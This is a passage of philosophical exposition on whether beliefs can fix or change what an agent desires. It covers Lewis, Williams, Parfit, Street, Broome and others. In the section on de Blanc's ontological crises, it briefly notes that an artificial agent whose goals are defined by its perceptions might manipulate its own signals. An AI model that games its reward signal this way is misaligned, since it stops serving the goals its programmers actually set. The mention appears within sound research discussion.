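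Dropping Invariance doesn't save the thesis. On Jeffrey's scale, everything an agent is certain of has the same neutral desirability. The thesis would therefore require a patient who knows her result is clear and a patient who knows hers is bad to be equally confident that their results are good, which is absurd if "good" has a fixed meaning. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that, even on Broome's view, the contents of propositions about goodness must shift when an agent learns something. But they add that the ranking of worlds from worst to best can stay the same, even as each world's distance from neutral changes. Someone who believes in objective values can accept this more easily than the idea that "good" reports approval, but it still gives up a fixed A*.

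Lewis had a separate argument for Invariance, based on possibilities so complete that they specify even what is good. He asked how good it would be if pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer excruciating, everlasting pain. He was confident that pain is not good, but he said he would have to call this possibility good because it includes the claim that pain is good. Bradley and Stefánsson object that a possibility this complete would have to include a claim about its own goodness, and that an anti-Humean need not believe in such self-referential claims.

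Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, avoid these claims by separating propositions about plain facts from propositions about value. If the two kinds are probabilistically independent, and agents learn only plain facts, then both Invariance and a restricted version of the thesis survive. The colleague's remark mixes fact and value, so it no longer causes trouble. However, independence is implausible for ordinary propositions. Whether it would be good for Meane to get the job depends on further facts, such as how Meane treats students, and the department's decision may be evidence about those facts. Bradley and List think the thesis is least objectionable when it is limited to complete descriptions of the facts, but that version, like Broome's, explains little about the particular beliefs that seem to motivate people.

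### Did Lewis describe his opponents fairly?

According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, most of Lewis's critics, including Ruth Weintraub and Daskal, accept the proof but doubt that the thesis states the anti-Humean view well. The example of Ann and Bob supports them, since no sensible anti-Humean would measure how good a rescue is by how sure we are that it is good. But Lewis also considered a version with many degrees of goodness, in which V(A) is A's expected degree of goodness. The woman waiting for news is a counterexample to that version too, because the version reduces to the original thesis for someone who gives credence only to degrees of goodness 0 and 1.

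Campbell's own objection is that Lewis misunderstood what A* has to be. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good that H is true and trivially not good that it is false, so the thesis gives H a desirability of 1 and "not H" a desirability of 0. Campbell then uses the rule that desirability is a weighted average to derive V(A) = C(H given A). If the thesis is true, the agent's credence in A* must therefore equal its credence in H given A. That credence is already conditional on A, so learning A cannot change it. On this view, Lewis's division of the possibilities into four begs the question, because it treats A* as a separate proposition that can be true or false whether or not A is true.

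Campbell may well be right about what we usually mean by saying that something would be good. But the thesis claims that A* is a proposition, and Lewis had argued in 1976 that no ordinary proposition can always have a probability equal to a conditional probability. Campbell admits that Lewis could appeal to this result, but replies that it is controversial and would be a different argument. Even so, if A* is an ordinary proposition, the woman's credences refute the thesis, and if A* must behave as Campbell says, Lewis's earlier result suggests that no such proposition exists.

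### What the proof excludes

Lewis's proof rules out the view that how much a rational agent wants something always equals its credence in a fixed proposition about what is good, including the version on which a desire is a besire that is equally strong as a desire and as a belief. But Nagel could accept the proof, since he held only that a belief can produce a desire. Even if desire and credence did always match, that would not refute the Humean theory of motivation. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, Smith allowed that rationality might require certain beliefs and desires to occur together, even though they are distinct states.

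The proof also leaves untouched a much stronger anti-Humean view. Campbell describes how Huw Price replied to Lewis in 1989 by suggesting that V(A) equals C(A* given A), the quantity that stayed at 0.6 when the woman heard her colleague's remark. Lewis answered that this amounts to

V(A) = C(G given A)

where G says that something objectively good happens. On this view, any two rational agents with the same credences want the same things to the same degree. Lewis called it a comparatively unproblematic form of anti-Humeanism and did not try to refute it. His target was the more modest view that beliefs determine what each agent wants although equally rational and well-informed agents may want different things.

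The stronger view is consistent with Jeffrey's theory, because the probability of G given A obeys the same averaging rule as the desirability of A. An agent's desires could therefore depend entirely on its beliefs without breaking any law of decision theory. Lewis's proof thus does not show that beliefs and desires are unconnected.

But the same equation describes a fanatical supporter of the 49ers if G is the proposition that the 49ers win. Everything else matters to him only as far as it makes a win more likely. His desires also depend entirely on his credences, and he can be as consistent as someone who cares only about the objective good. An anti-Humean would need an argument from outside decision theory to show that reason requires one G and not the other.

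## Would full knowledge of the facts change what an agent wants?

A fan who cares only whether the 49ers win might lose interest in them if he knew more. For instance, he may never have imagined how his obsession looks to his children. If enough knowledge would lead every rational agent to give up such a goal, goals would depend on beliefs even though no law of decision theory connects them.

Almost everyone accepts at least that correcting a false belief changes what an agent wants as a means to an end. In Bernard Williams's example from *Internal and external reasons*, a man wants to drink from a bottle of petrol because he believes it is gin. If someone tells him what is in the bottle, he will stop wanting to drink it, but he will still want gin. Williams thinks the man has no reason to drink the petrol, though his false belief would explain why he drank it, and drinking it would be rational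 given that belief.

Smith (1988) points out in *Reason and Desire* that true beliefs are not quite enough to make a person's desires rational. Someone may want a Picasso and know that the painting in front of him is one, yet not want to buy it. Unless he has another desire that conflicts with buying it, he is irrational, even though he has made no mistake about the facts. The harder question is therefore what an agent would want if it knew the facts and reasoned well.

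### Williams on reasons

Williams thought that whether full knowledge would change what an agent wants depends on what the agent wants to begin with. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what she already cares about, could lead her to do it. What she cares about includes her loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as her desires in the ordinary sense. Deliberation includes more than finding means to an end. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may have to decide what would count as one, and someone with conflicting aims may have to decide which matters more. Imagination can also create or remove a desire. A man who wants to live in the country may stop wanting to once he properly imagines the winters.

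In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. Even if his family learned this, they would still think he has what Williams calls an external reason to enlist, one that does not depend on his motives.

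Williams argues that claims of this kind are very probably all false. If Owen has a reason to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason. But a reason that holds whatever his motives are cannot by itself explain his enlisting. He would have to come to believe in it and acquire a new motive in doing so. A stirring speech might have this effect, but a defender of external reasons must claim that Owen would acquire the motive by deliberating correctly. Williams cannot see how he would, because by hypothesis Owen has no existing motive from which deliberation could lead him to the new one.

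*The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* argues that philosophers have widely misunderstood Williams's argument. On the usual reading, its last step is open to doubt. Christine Korsgaard objected, as Smith explains, that we cannot know how far reasoning can take Owen until we know what the principles of reasoning are. Suppose one of them were that anyone who believes she can help another person get what he wants should want to help. A rational person could then acquire a desire from a belief, just as she acquires one belief from others, though Smith thought the belief would explain the desire without being a motive for it. Korsgaard did not claim that this shows there is such a principle, but Williams has not ruled it out.

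Williams's view also has the awkward consequence that someone who needs medicine may have no reason to take it. When we say that a man with no interest in his health has such a reason, Williams thinks we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well. If we are wrong, and his indifference does not come from a false belief or poor deliberation, Williams accepts that the man has no reason to take the medicine. We can still call him imprudent, but Williams thinks it is "bluff" to call him irrational.

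### The fully informed self

Some philosophers have used the effects of information on a person's wants to define what is good for her. They start from the idea that her good must be connected to what she wants. Otherwise, as Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, it is unclear why she should take an interest in it. But people often want things that turn out badly. In an example from Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Her good seems to depend on what she would want if she knew more.

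Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that we should use "good" to mean what a person would still want after "cognitive psychotherapy". *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes this therapy as repeatedly and vividly picturing every piece of available information that could affect the desire in question. The information comes from logic, public evidence and the science of the day, and nobody tells the person what to want. A smoker might lose the desire for cigarettes after picturing a diseased lung often enough. If the desire survived the therapy, it would be rational by Brandt's standard.

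Velleman objects that people can present the same facts in different ways, with different effects on what someone wants. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation or that 10 per cent die. A photograph, a graph and a diary may all be accurate and still leave the patient with different wishes. Brandt cannot just choose the most vivid one, because each may be as vivid as its medium allows. So the facts alone do not determine which desires a person would keep after learning them. Loeb objects that Brandt's reference to the science of the day would make a person's good depend on when she lived.

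Peter Railton's version replaces therapy with advice, asking what an agent's fully informed self would want his actual self to want. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) explains why. Suppose that an uneducated labourer, if fully informed, would know the joy of proving difficult theorems and would want to spend his life on them. This has little bearing on what is good for him as he is. An informed self can take that difference into account. For example, he might drink fine wines but not want his actual self to pay for them, because he knows that a man without a trained palate wouldn't enjoy them enough.

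Shemmer doubts that Railton's account of what is good for someone is complete, because the adviser needs some standard for deciding what to recommend. A man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path isn't thinking of the neighbour's good, and an adviser who wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self might be equally selfish. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what Railton was trying to define. Information might also change the adviser in ways that reason permits but doesn't require. If it led him to convert to a religion, he might want his actual self to convert too, although that self could reasonably refuse.

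Connie Rosati raised a related problem. In a review of her work, Norlin (1995) describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. An adviser who understood how this felt to the friends would have to empathise with them, and might want the woman to stop. But if she lacks empathy, she may not care what such a person wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to follow the advice of an imaginary self who loves it. Rosati also complains that these theories identify people with their current motives and neglect their ideals of what to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that those ideals are themselves among a person's motives. This seems right, but it doesn't help with a woman who has no ideal of becoming kinder.

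A more basic question is why anyone who thinks that wanting things makes them good should care whether those wants are informed. David Enoch argued in 2005 that we check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, we would have no such reason to check it. Sobel's example suggests an answer. The woman wants to marry her sweetheart because she imagines a happy marriage, and she learns that this marriage would not be happy. But this answer supports only correcting her picture of what she wants, and gives her no reason to defer to someone whom information has turned into a different kind of person.

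### Could one mind hold every experience?

Some of the relevant facts are about what it is like to live a certain way, and it may be impossible to learn them all. Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) gives the example of choosing between a religious life and a secular one. Each choice would make someone a different person with different values. In Norlin's summary, an adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness would have to be so changeable that he had no personality of his own on which to base a preference.

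Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reached a similar conclusion by considering how someone might sample different lives. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by Gwern on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two methods that Sobel discussed. In the serial method, the adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all. But someone who remembers being a surgeon and a nun cannot experience a remote valley the way a villager who has never left it does. In the amnesia method, the adviser forgets each life before beginning the next. This avoids that problem, but her verdicts may conflict. She may have thought the surgeon's life empty while she was a nun and the nun's life wasted while she was a surgeon, and she would not know which verdict to trust even if she recovered both memories.

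Gwern replies that this shows only that the adviser might make mistakes, as any judge might. Stephen Campbell compared the adviser's task to ranking flavours of ice cream, which people manage well enough without perfect precision. Rosati would reject the comparison, because choosing a life may give us new tastes, whereas eating licorice ice cream doesn't. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that trying to imagine an ideal adviser leads to difficulties, but not that such an adviser is impossible. He also notes that her arguments don't apply to theories that require only the information a person can absorb.

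The critics seem right that no one person could fully share the outlooks of both the nun and the surgeon at once. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limits these theories remove help shape our ability to value anything. A more modest theory, which requires only that people be better informed, avoids the problem but no longer gives a single answer. Someone who spends a month in a convent and someone who spends a month in a hospital both become better informed, and they may want different things as a result.

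### Would fully rational agents agree?

Railton and Brandt could accept that fully informed people would still want different things. But Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that there are no normative reasons at all unless fully rational agents would converge in their desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. For Smith, a fully rational agent is roughly one that has all relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates as Williams describes. He added that the agent must not be depressed or apathetic, and must try to make its desires coherent and justified.

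Smith treated tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so the convergence he had in mind doesn't require everyone to prefer beer to wine. A beer drinker can agree that if she preferred wine, the wine list would give her a reason to visit a certain bar. Allan Gibbard distinguished tastes from ideals. He dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in a situation where he likes it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would enjoy cruelty. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) shows that fully rational agents would still have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and would have to share all their ideals. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, without thinking that everyone else should. Smith's convergence would rule out such personal ideals.

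His evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. This is weak support for a claim about all rational agents, because the people who have argued with one another so far had similar childhoods and needed much the same things. Williams could explain their agreement by the motives they already shared.

Smith also thought that without convergence, two people who disagreed about reasons would be talking about different things, one about reasons-for-her and the other about reasons-for-him. Sobel answers that they can disagree about whether some third person has a reason to do something. On Williams's view, they are disagreeing about what that person would want after sound deliberation, and one of them can be wrong about that, just as one of them can be wrong about how red wine affects the body. Smith also objected that desires are arbitrary, and so cannot provide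 reasons, if they depend on where a person happened to start. Sobel finds it coherent that his preference for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose it, although he could be perfectly rational without that preference. If Smith were right, someone who had deliberated perfectly would have no reason to do anything once she learned that other perfect deliberators wanted something else.

Copp rejects the assumption, shared by Smith and many other philosophers, that a person's reasons depend on what she would desire if she were fully rational. Consider a woman who can't tell which of two mushrooms is poisonous. She seems to have a reason to look them up, but a fully informed version of her would have no desire to look anything up and would simply want her to eat the safe one. Smith can reply that his theory is about what there is objectively reason to do, and that what is sensible for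 her also depends on her limited evidence. This reply answers the mushroom example, but it doesn't make it more likely that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. Smith now calls his approach in the book "a dead end", though he still aims to show that morality applies to every reflective agent.

### Shared evidence and opposed preferences

We can say more exactly when agents will agree about facts. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two agents who watch the same endless series of observations. Let P and Q be the agents' probability functions. Suppose that P and Q give zero probability to exactly the same events, and that both agents update by conditionalization on everything they see. Then each agent is certain from the start that

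largest value of |P(E given *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − Q(E given *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)| → 0 as *n* grows

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the first *n* observations and E can be any event in the rest of the series. In other words, their predictions merge.

The condition about zero probabilities matters. If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads exactly one time in ten, no run of heads will change her mind, and she will never agree with someone who is open to other possibilities. The theorem also doesn't specify how long agreement will take.

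Suppose Anna wants as many foxes as possible to live on a certain hill, and Bert wants as few as possible, each for its own sake. They have a new vaccine for fox cubs, and both know that 30 per cent of unvaccinated cubs survive. Anna begins as if she had already seen nine vaccinated cubs survive and one die, while Bert begins as if he had seen one survive and nine die. If *k* of the next *n* vaccinated cubs survive, her credence that another will survive is (9 + *k*) / (10 + *n*), and his is (1 + *k*) / (10 + *n*). Utilities do not appear in either formula, and the gap between the two credences is always 8 / (10 + *n*), however many cubs survive.

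| Evidence | Anna's credence | Bert's credence | Anna prefers | Bert prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | Vaccine | Vaccine |
| 54 of 90 survive | 0.63 | 0.55 | Vaccine | No vaccine |
| 594 of 990 survive | 0.603 | 0.595 | Vaccine | No vaccine |

At first, Anna and Bert both want to vaccinate the fox cubs. Anna wants the cubs to live and thinks the vaccine will save them, while Bert wants them dead and thinks it will kill them. As their predictions converge, they begin to disagree about whether to vaccinate. More evidence of the same kind will bring their predictions as close together as we like, but it won't bring Anna and Bert any closer to agreeing on whether the foxes should live.

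In this example, Anna's and Bert's utilities stay the same by assumption, because conditionalization is a rule for revising credences and the model has no rule for revising utilities. The example therefore doesn't show that evidence could never change what they want. Someone who shares Smith's hopes could add a rule on which learning certain facts about foxes changes how much a rational agent values foxes. That rule would need its own defence, because the arguments for conditionalization don't support it.

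### Goals whose objects do not exist

Facts can still bear on what an agent wants for its own sake. Suppose a widow writes for years to a sick man abroad and wants him to recover for his sake. Then she learns that a gang of swindlers invented him. Her wish for his recovery was a final desire, since she didn't want it as a means to anything else, but it depended on her belief that he existed. Now that she is certain he doesn't, the wish can no longer affect her choices, because none of them can make his recovery more likely, though nothing she learned shows that it was a bad thing to want.

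Her discovery doesn't determine what she will want instead. She may turn to helping real patients or decide never to trust a stranger again, depending on what else she cares about, including why the letters mattered to her.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examines a more systematic version of this problem. An ontology, in his sense, is an agent's model of what its surroundings consist of. He imagines an artificial agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, or may not mention them at all. The agent may know far more than before and yet have no way of telling which states of the world satisfy its goal.

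One way to avoid this is to define goals by what the agent perceives, since its possible sensations stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers usually care about the outside world, and the agent might learn to manipulate its own signals. He proposes translating the goal from the old model into the new one. If *U* gives the value of each state in the old model, and a function φ turns each state in the new model into probabilities for states in the old one, then the value of a new state is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. He chooses φ and a second function for the reverse translation so that the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating that result back should give nearly the same prediction as using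 the original model directly. Predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. He ran a search program ten times to find the best translation between the old corridor and the new one. The best result matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and treated the new middle place as about equally likely to be the old second or third place. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

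The answer is less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the third place from the left, which was also the second from the right. In a corridor with five places, those are two different places. De Blanc's translation gives the fourth place from the left a value of 1 and the third a value of about 0.5, so the agent would move to the fourth. But an agent that cared about being third from the left would then end up in the wrong place. The length of the corridor doesn't show which description mattered to the agent. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and says that it works only for a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. Even a perfect translation would need some rule about what to preserve, and that rule would partly determine the goal.

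### Wanting whatever is right

Another agent might have the goal of doing whatever is right. A young man with this goal might at first think it requires him to obey his parents. If he concludes after years of study that it requires him to reduce suffering, he might leave home to work in a refugee camp. His life would change greatly, but his final goal might remain the same, much as the thirsty man still wanted gin.

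Whether facts can guide him depends on what rightness is. If rightness is a natural property, as Boyd thought goodness might be, he could discover what it is by investigating the world. If Moore was right, he would also need to grasp some basic truths about value. If Ayer was right, there is no such property to discover, and he is in the same position as the widow.

Such an agent best fits the idea that knowledge leads to good aims, but only because it started with an aim that moral knowledge could direct. Bert, who simply wants fewer foxes, could learn everything the young man learned and use it to predict which of his neighbours will object. The young man may also change more deeply. If he comes to care about refugees for their own sake, and would go on helping them even if he lost all interest in morality, he has acquired a new final desire. His beliefs helped produce it, but so did his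 wish to do right and the months he spent among people who needed him.

### Where a value came from

People sometimes doubt a value when they learn where it came from. Natural selection plausibly explains why parents care more about their own children than about strangers, since parents who did so left more descendants. It is less clear whether knowing this should make a parent care any less.

Sharon Street used evolutionary explanations of our values against moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes are. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argued that evolution has deeply influenced what people value, and asked how this influence is related to the truths that realists believe in. If they are unrelated, evolution could have pushed us towards those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence, and most of our value judgements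 are probably mistaken. If they are related, the realist has to explain how, presumably by saying that our ancestors survived because they could recognise what is good. Street thought a simpler scientific explanation was better. People who judged that they should look after their children raised more of them, whether or not the judgement was true.

Street rejected realism and held that what is valuable depends on our attitudes, so the origin of those attitudes need not count against them. She did not conclude that parents should stop valuing their children, and a parent who accepts her whole argument may change their theory of value without changing what they value.

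In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer thought that evolution undermines some values and not others. They addressed a problem that troubled the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He found it self-evident that we should give equal weight to everyone's good, but could not dismiss the opposing principle that it is rational to put one's own good first. They pointed out that evolution easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, but not why anyone would accept complete impartiality towards strangers, which seems to reduce a person's chances of having descendants. They suggested that we grasp impartiality through a general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful but also lets us do mathematics that was no use to our ancestors.

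This is a possible answer to Street, but it gives less support to impartiality than it seems to. Culture might explain the belief just as well as reason does, since religions and trading cities have benefited from concern for strangers. The principle also requires us to weigh everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what that good is. De Lazari-Radek and Singer presumably count pain as bad, yet few attitudes have a clearer evolutionary explanation than our hatred of pain. If that explanation undermines the belief that pain is bad, we have little left to weigh impartially. If it doesn't, we need to know why a similar explanation undermines a mother's belief that she should put her children first.

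Even if their argument succeeds, its effect on the mother depends on why she wants her children to do well. If she cares more about them only because she thinks they objectively matter more than other children, then losing this belief gives her a reason to change, just as the widow had one after her discovery. Most parents are probably not like this. They would still want their children to do well after agreeing that no child objectively matters more than another.

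Information can therefore lead an agent to revise a final goal if the agent's commitment to it rests on a belief that something exists, has certain features or is good. If the information doesn't contradict a belief the commitment rests on, it can only change how the agent pursues the goal, unless it happens to change the agent in some other way. The 49ers supporter would have a reason to reconsider if he admired the team for its honesty and learned that it had cheated for years. If he just wants it to win, he could watch films of its matches until he was sick of football, but this might be closer to curing him of the desire than to arguing him out of it. Williams thought there was no fixed boundary between the two.

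## Does reason rule out some goals?

The 49ers supporter might learn every relevant fact about football and about his family, and still want only a win. If he is still open to rational criticism, the fault must be in what he wants, not in what he believes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that some desires can be criticised in this way. His best-known example is a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would knowingly choose a painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit wrote, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

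Hume thought that a desire can't be contrary to reason because it can't be false. Parfit answered that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that our reasons for acting are rarely our desires. If someone reads a book because it is witty, her reason is the book's wit, which makes reading it worth wanting. On this view, a desire is irrational if its object is in no respect worth wanting. For example, it would be irrational to want agony because it falls on a Tuesday, since the day doesn't make agony worth having.

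This doesn't rule out most odd desires. Parfit thought it could not be irrational to love cold showers or to hate the sound of squeaking chalk, and he called Nagel's imaginary wish for parsley on the moon "an excellent whim". He was most confident that desires are irrational when they treat equal pains differently because of an arbitrary line. One of his imaginary men cares half as much about anything more than a year away, so he would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months. Another gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of him but won't help those who live a quarter of a mile beyond that.

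These men exaggerate common attitudes, since most people care more about the near future and about their neighbours. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit said that if postponing an ordeal will make it worse, the fact that it would come later is no reason to postpone it. On this view, many people are irrational whenever they put off going to the dentist. That makes the future-Tuesday man more like us, but it also makes the charge of irrationality less certain. In *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025), Podgorski finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common-sense view that only some ways of caring about time are rational.

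A Humean might accept a rule against arbitrary distinctions, because it restricts combinations of desires without ruling out any single desire. But Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, points out that the future-Tuesday man could follow such a rule by ceasing to care about future agony on any day, which would hardly make him more reasonable. Parfit later claimed that everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony, whatever they now care about. If reasons came only from present desires, a person without the relevant desires would have no such reason. Parfit concluded that reasons do not come from desires, and called this reasoning the Agony Argument.

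Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts that we all have a reason now to avoid future agony but thinks that desires can explain it. According to Chappell, Sobel suggests that someone who will later have a reason to get something already has a reason to help bring it about. When Tuesday comes the man will want the pain to stop, so on Monday he has a reason to choose Wednesday. This gives the right answer about the operation, though Williams could not accept it, because the man's present motives might never lead him to that choice. Chappell objects that Sobel's suggestion gives the man a reason to act but no reason to care. The suggestion would also give a future desire *for* agony the same standing as a future desire to avoid it.

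### Street's coherent eccentrics

Street defended the future-Tuesday man in a 2009 paper. She thought he seems irrational mainly because Parfit describes him in so little detail, and that when we fill in the details he looks strange but not mistaken.

Chappell discusses Street's defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). There are two ways to fill in the details. In one, which is closer to Parfit's text, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he might pay £10 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and early on Tuesday he would pay another £10 to move it back. Street describes the earlier and later stages of his life as at war with each other. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body every Tuesday. We may then object to what the Monday man does to the Tuesday man for the same reason we object to cruelty, not because his preferences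 are irrational.

In the other version, the man's preferences stay the same all week. Street calls him Indy and imagines that some odd evolutionary history has made him as detached from pain every Tuesday as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, so the prospect of Tuesday pain doesn't trouble him on other days either. Chappell replies that Indy may not really suffer on Tuesdays, in which case he is only choosing to have pain when it won't bother him. To test this, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and a machine that will make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses the Wednesday suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the machine, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's man.

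This shows that much of the effect of Street's description comes from removing the suffering from the example. But she could still say that Indy makes no mistake in choosing the machine, since he knows exactly how it will feel and the choice doesn't frustrate any of his other desires. Chappell relies on the intuition that the choice is crazy, and that intuition might reflect only our own horror of pain, which is hard to set aside when we imagine someone who doesn't share it.

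Street called people like Indy "ideally coherent eccentrics" and borrowed other examples from Gibbard. One is a coherent anorexic who would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to keep her alive. Real anorexia often involves false beliefs about one's body, but this woman has none, and vividly picturing her own death doesn't change her mind. Gibbard used her to ask what "rational" means. Two people could agree on every fact about her, including how coherent she is, and still disagree about whether it is rational for her to starve. He concluded that calling a choice rational expresses one's acceptance of norms that permit it, rather than describing the choice.

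Another example is a coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. If reasons depend on an agent's attitudes, he seems to have every reason to torture people and none to stop. A reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013) discusses Street's answer, which distinguishes moral reasons from what someone has reason to do overall. Caligula's acts can be monstrous, and the rest of us can have excellent reasons to lock him up, even if nothing he cares about counts against what he does. Parfit would say this omits the most important point, that Caligula is wrong about what is worth doing.

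Parfit also warned that if reasons for caring are too strange to exist, reasons for believing must be too, and we might as well give up philosophy and science. A Humean could answer that Caligula has a reason to respect evidence whatever his goals are, because he needs accurate beliefs to find his victims. But that is only a practical reason to be accurate. It doesn't explain the kind of reason Parfit had in mind, which evidence gives us to believe even a useless truth.

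### Maurice's holiday

Someone who rejects Parfit's view might still hope that consistency limits what an agent can want. According to *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023), a set of attitudes is coherent, roughly, if they could all fit the world at once. Caligula's attitudes pass this test, since there could be a world in which everyone else suffers terribly and he knows it. Consistency is more likely to rule out circular preferences. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome defines a moderate Humean as someone who thinks no preference is irrational on its own but some combinations are. For example, moderate Humeans accept transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A.

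Broome gives the example of Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences look circular, and a moderate Humean seems bound to call them irrational.

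Maurice can reply that staying at home is not one outcome but two. Staying at home after refusing Rome is pleasant, while staying at home after refusing the mountains is shameful. His ranking is then

home, having refused Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having refused the mountains

and nothing in it is circular.

This defence seems fair, but anyone could use it. Three options make three pairs, so there are three choices. If we describe each option together with the alternative it was paired with, we get six outcomes, each of which appears in only one choice. The choices then share no outcomes, so they can't form a circle whatever anyone picks, and requiring transitive preferences wouldn't rule out any set of choices.

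Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's fear of being a coward might justify his caring about what he refused. If he cared only because "Rome" has fewer letters than "mountaineering", reason might require him to be indifferent, and his preferences would be circular again. But a requirement to be indifferent between two outcomes constrains a single preference, which the moderate Humean said reason could not do. Broome therefore thinks the moderate position is untenable, and that Humeans must either allow any pattern of choices or admit that reason rules out some individual preferences.

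The philosopher James Dreier defended the moderate view by distinguishing outcomes according to what the agent cares about. If Maurice cares which option he has refused, staying at home counts as two different outcomes, depending on the refusal, even if his concern is unreasonable. Otherwise it counts as one, and his preferences are circular. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* answers Broome similarly, arguing that decision theory presupposes a description of the choice that includes everything relevant to the agent.

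Broome can ask what it means to say that Maurice cares which invitation he refused, since nobody can offer him a choice between staying at home having refused Rome and staying at home having refused the mountains. But we can also learn what someone prefers from what he hopes. Suppose that Maurice stayed at home last summer and can't remember which invitation he turned down. If he hopes it was the one to Rome, his explanation is sincere, but if he doesn't mind which it was, he has no excuse for his circular preferences. Only someone who thinks a preference is just a disposition to choose would have to reject this test.

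Dreier's reply therefore saves the rule against circular preferences, but that rule does not exclude any final goal. An agent with circular preferences can become consistent by reversing any one of them, or by starting to care about which options it turns down. Street's Indy can rank every possible week by how much pain it contains outside Tuesday, and this ranking is as transitive as a ranking by total pain.

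### Nagel on prudence and altruism

Followers of Kant look for limits on goals in what a person already accepts when she acts. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel started with prudence. Suppose a woman will want milk tomorrow, but she has a reason to get it only while she wants it. She could then agree that she will have a reason to get milk in the morning and still see no reason to buy any this evening. Nagel thought she would be failing to treat her future as fully real. In his view, if she regards the present as one stage of her life among others, she must think that a reason for something to happen tomorrow is also a reason to prepare for it today.

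His argument for altruism replaces times with people:

1. I am one person among others, who are all equally real.
2. So I must be able to make the same judgements about my reasons from an impersonal standpoint, as if I did not know which person I was.
3. To judge that I have a reason to escape pain is, among other things, to accept a justification for wanting the pain to stop.
4. If my pain gave a reason only to me, the impersonal judgement that *this person* has a reason to escape it would not include any such acceptance.
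5. So anyone's pain must give everyone a reason to want it to stop.

The contested step is the demand that the impersonal judgement carry the same practical commitment as the personal one. An egoist can say, even from a fully impersonal standpoint, that every person has a reason to relieve his own pain. He accepts that other people are real, but thinks that each person's pain gives only that person a reason to relieve it. Nagel later accepted that some reasons belong only to particular people.

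According to Chappell, Parfit used the likeness between "now" and "I" more cautiously. Egoists say that it is irrational to prefer a small benefit today to a much greater one next year, because the timing makes no difference to how good the benefit is. But whose benefit it is makes no difference either. Parfit concluded that it is unstable to be neutral between times but biased between people. The egoist could resolve this instability either by starting to care about everyone or by ceasing to care about his own future.

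### Korsgaard on taking the means

Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that even the rule that we must take the means to our ends cannot come from desire. If she is right, Humeans cannot accept that rule while rejecting every other norm of practical reason.

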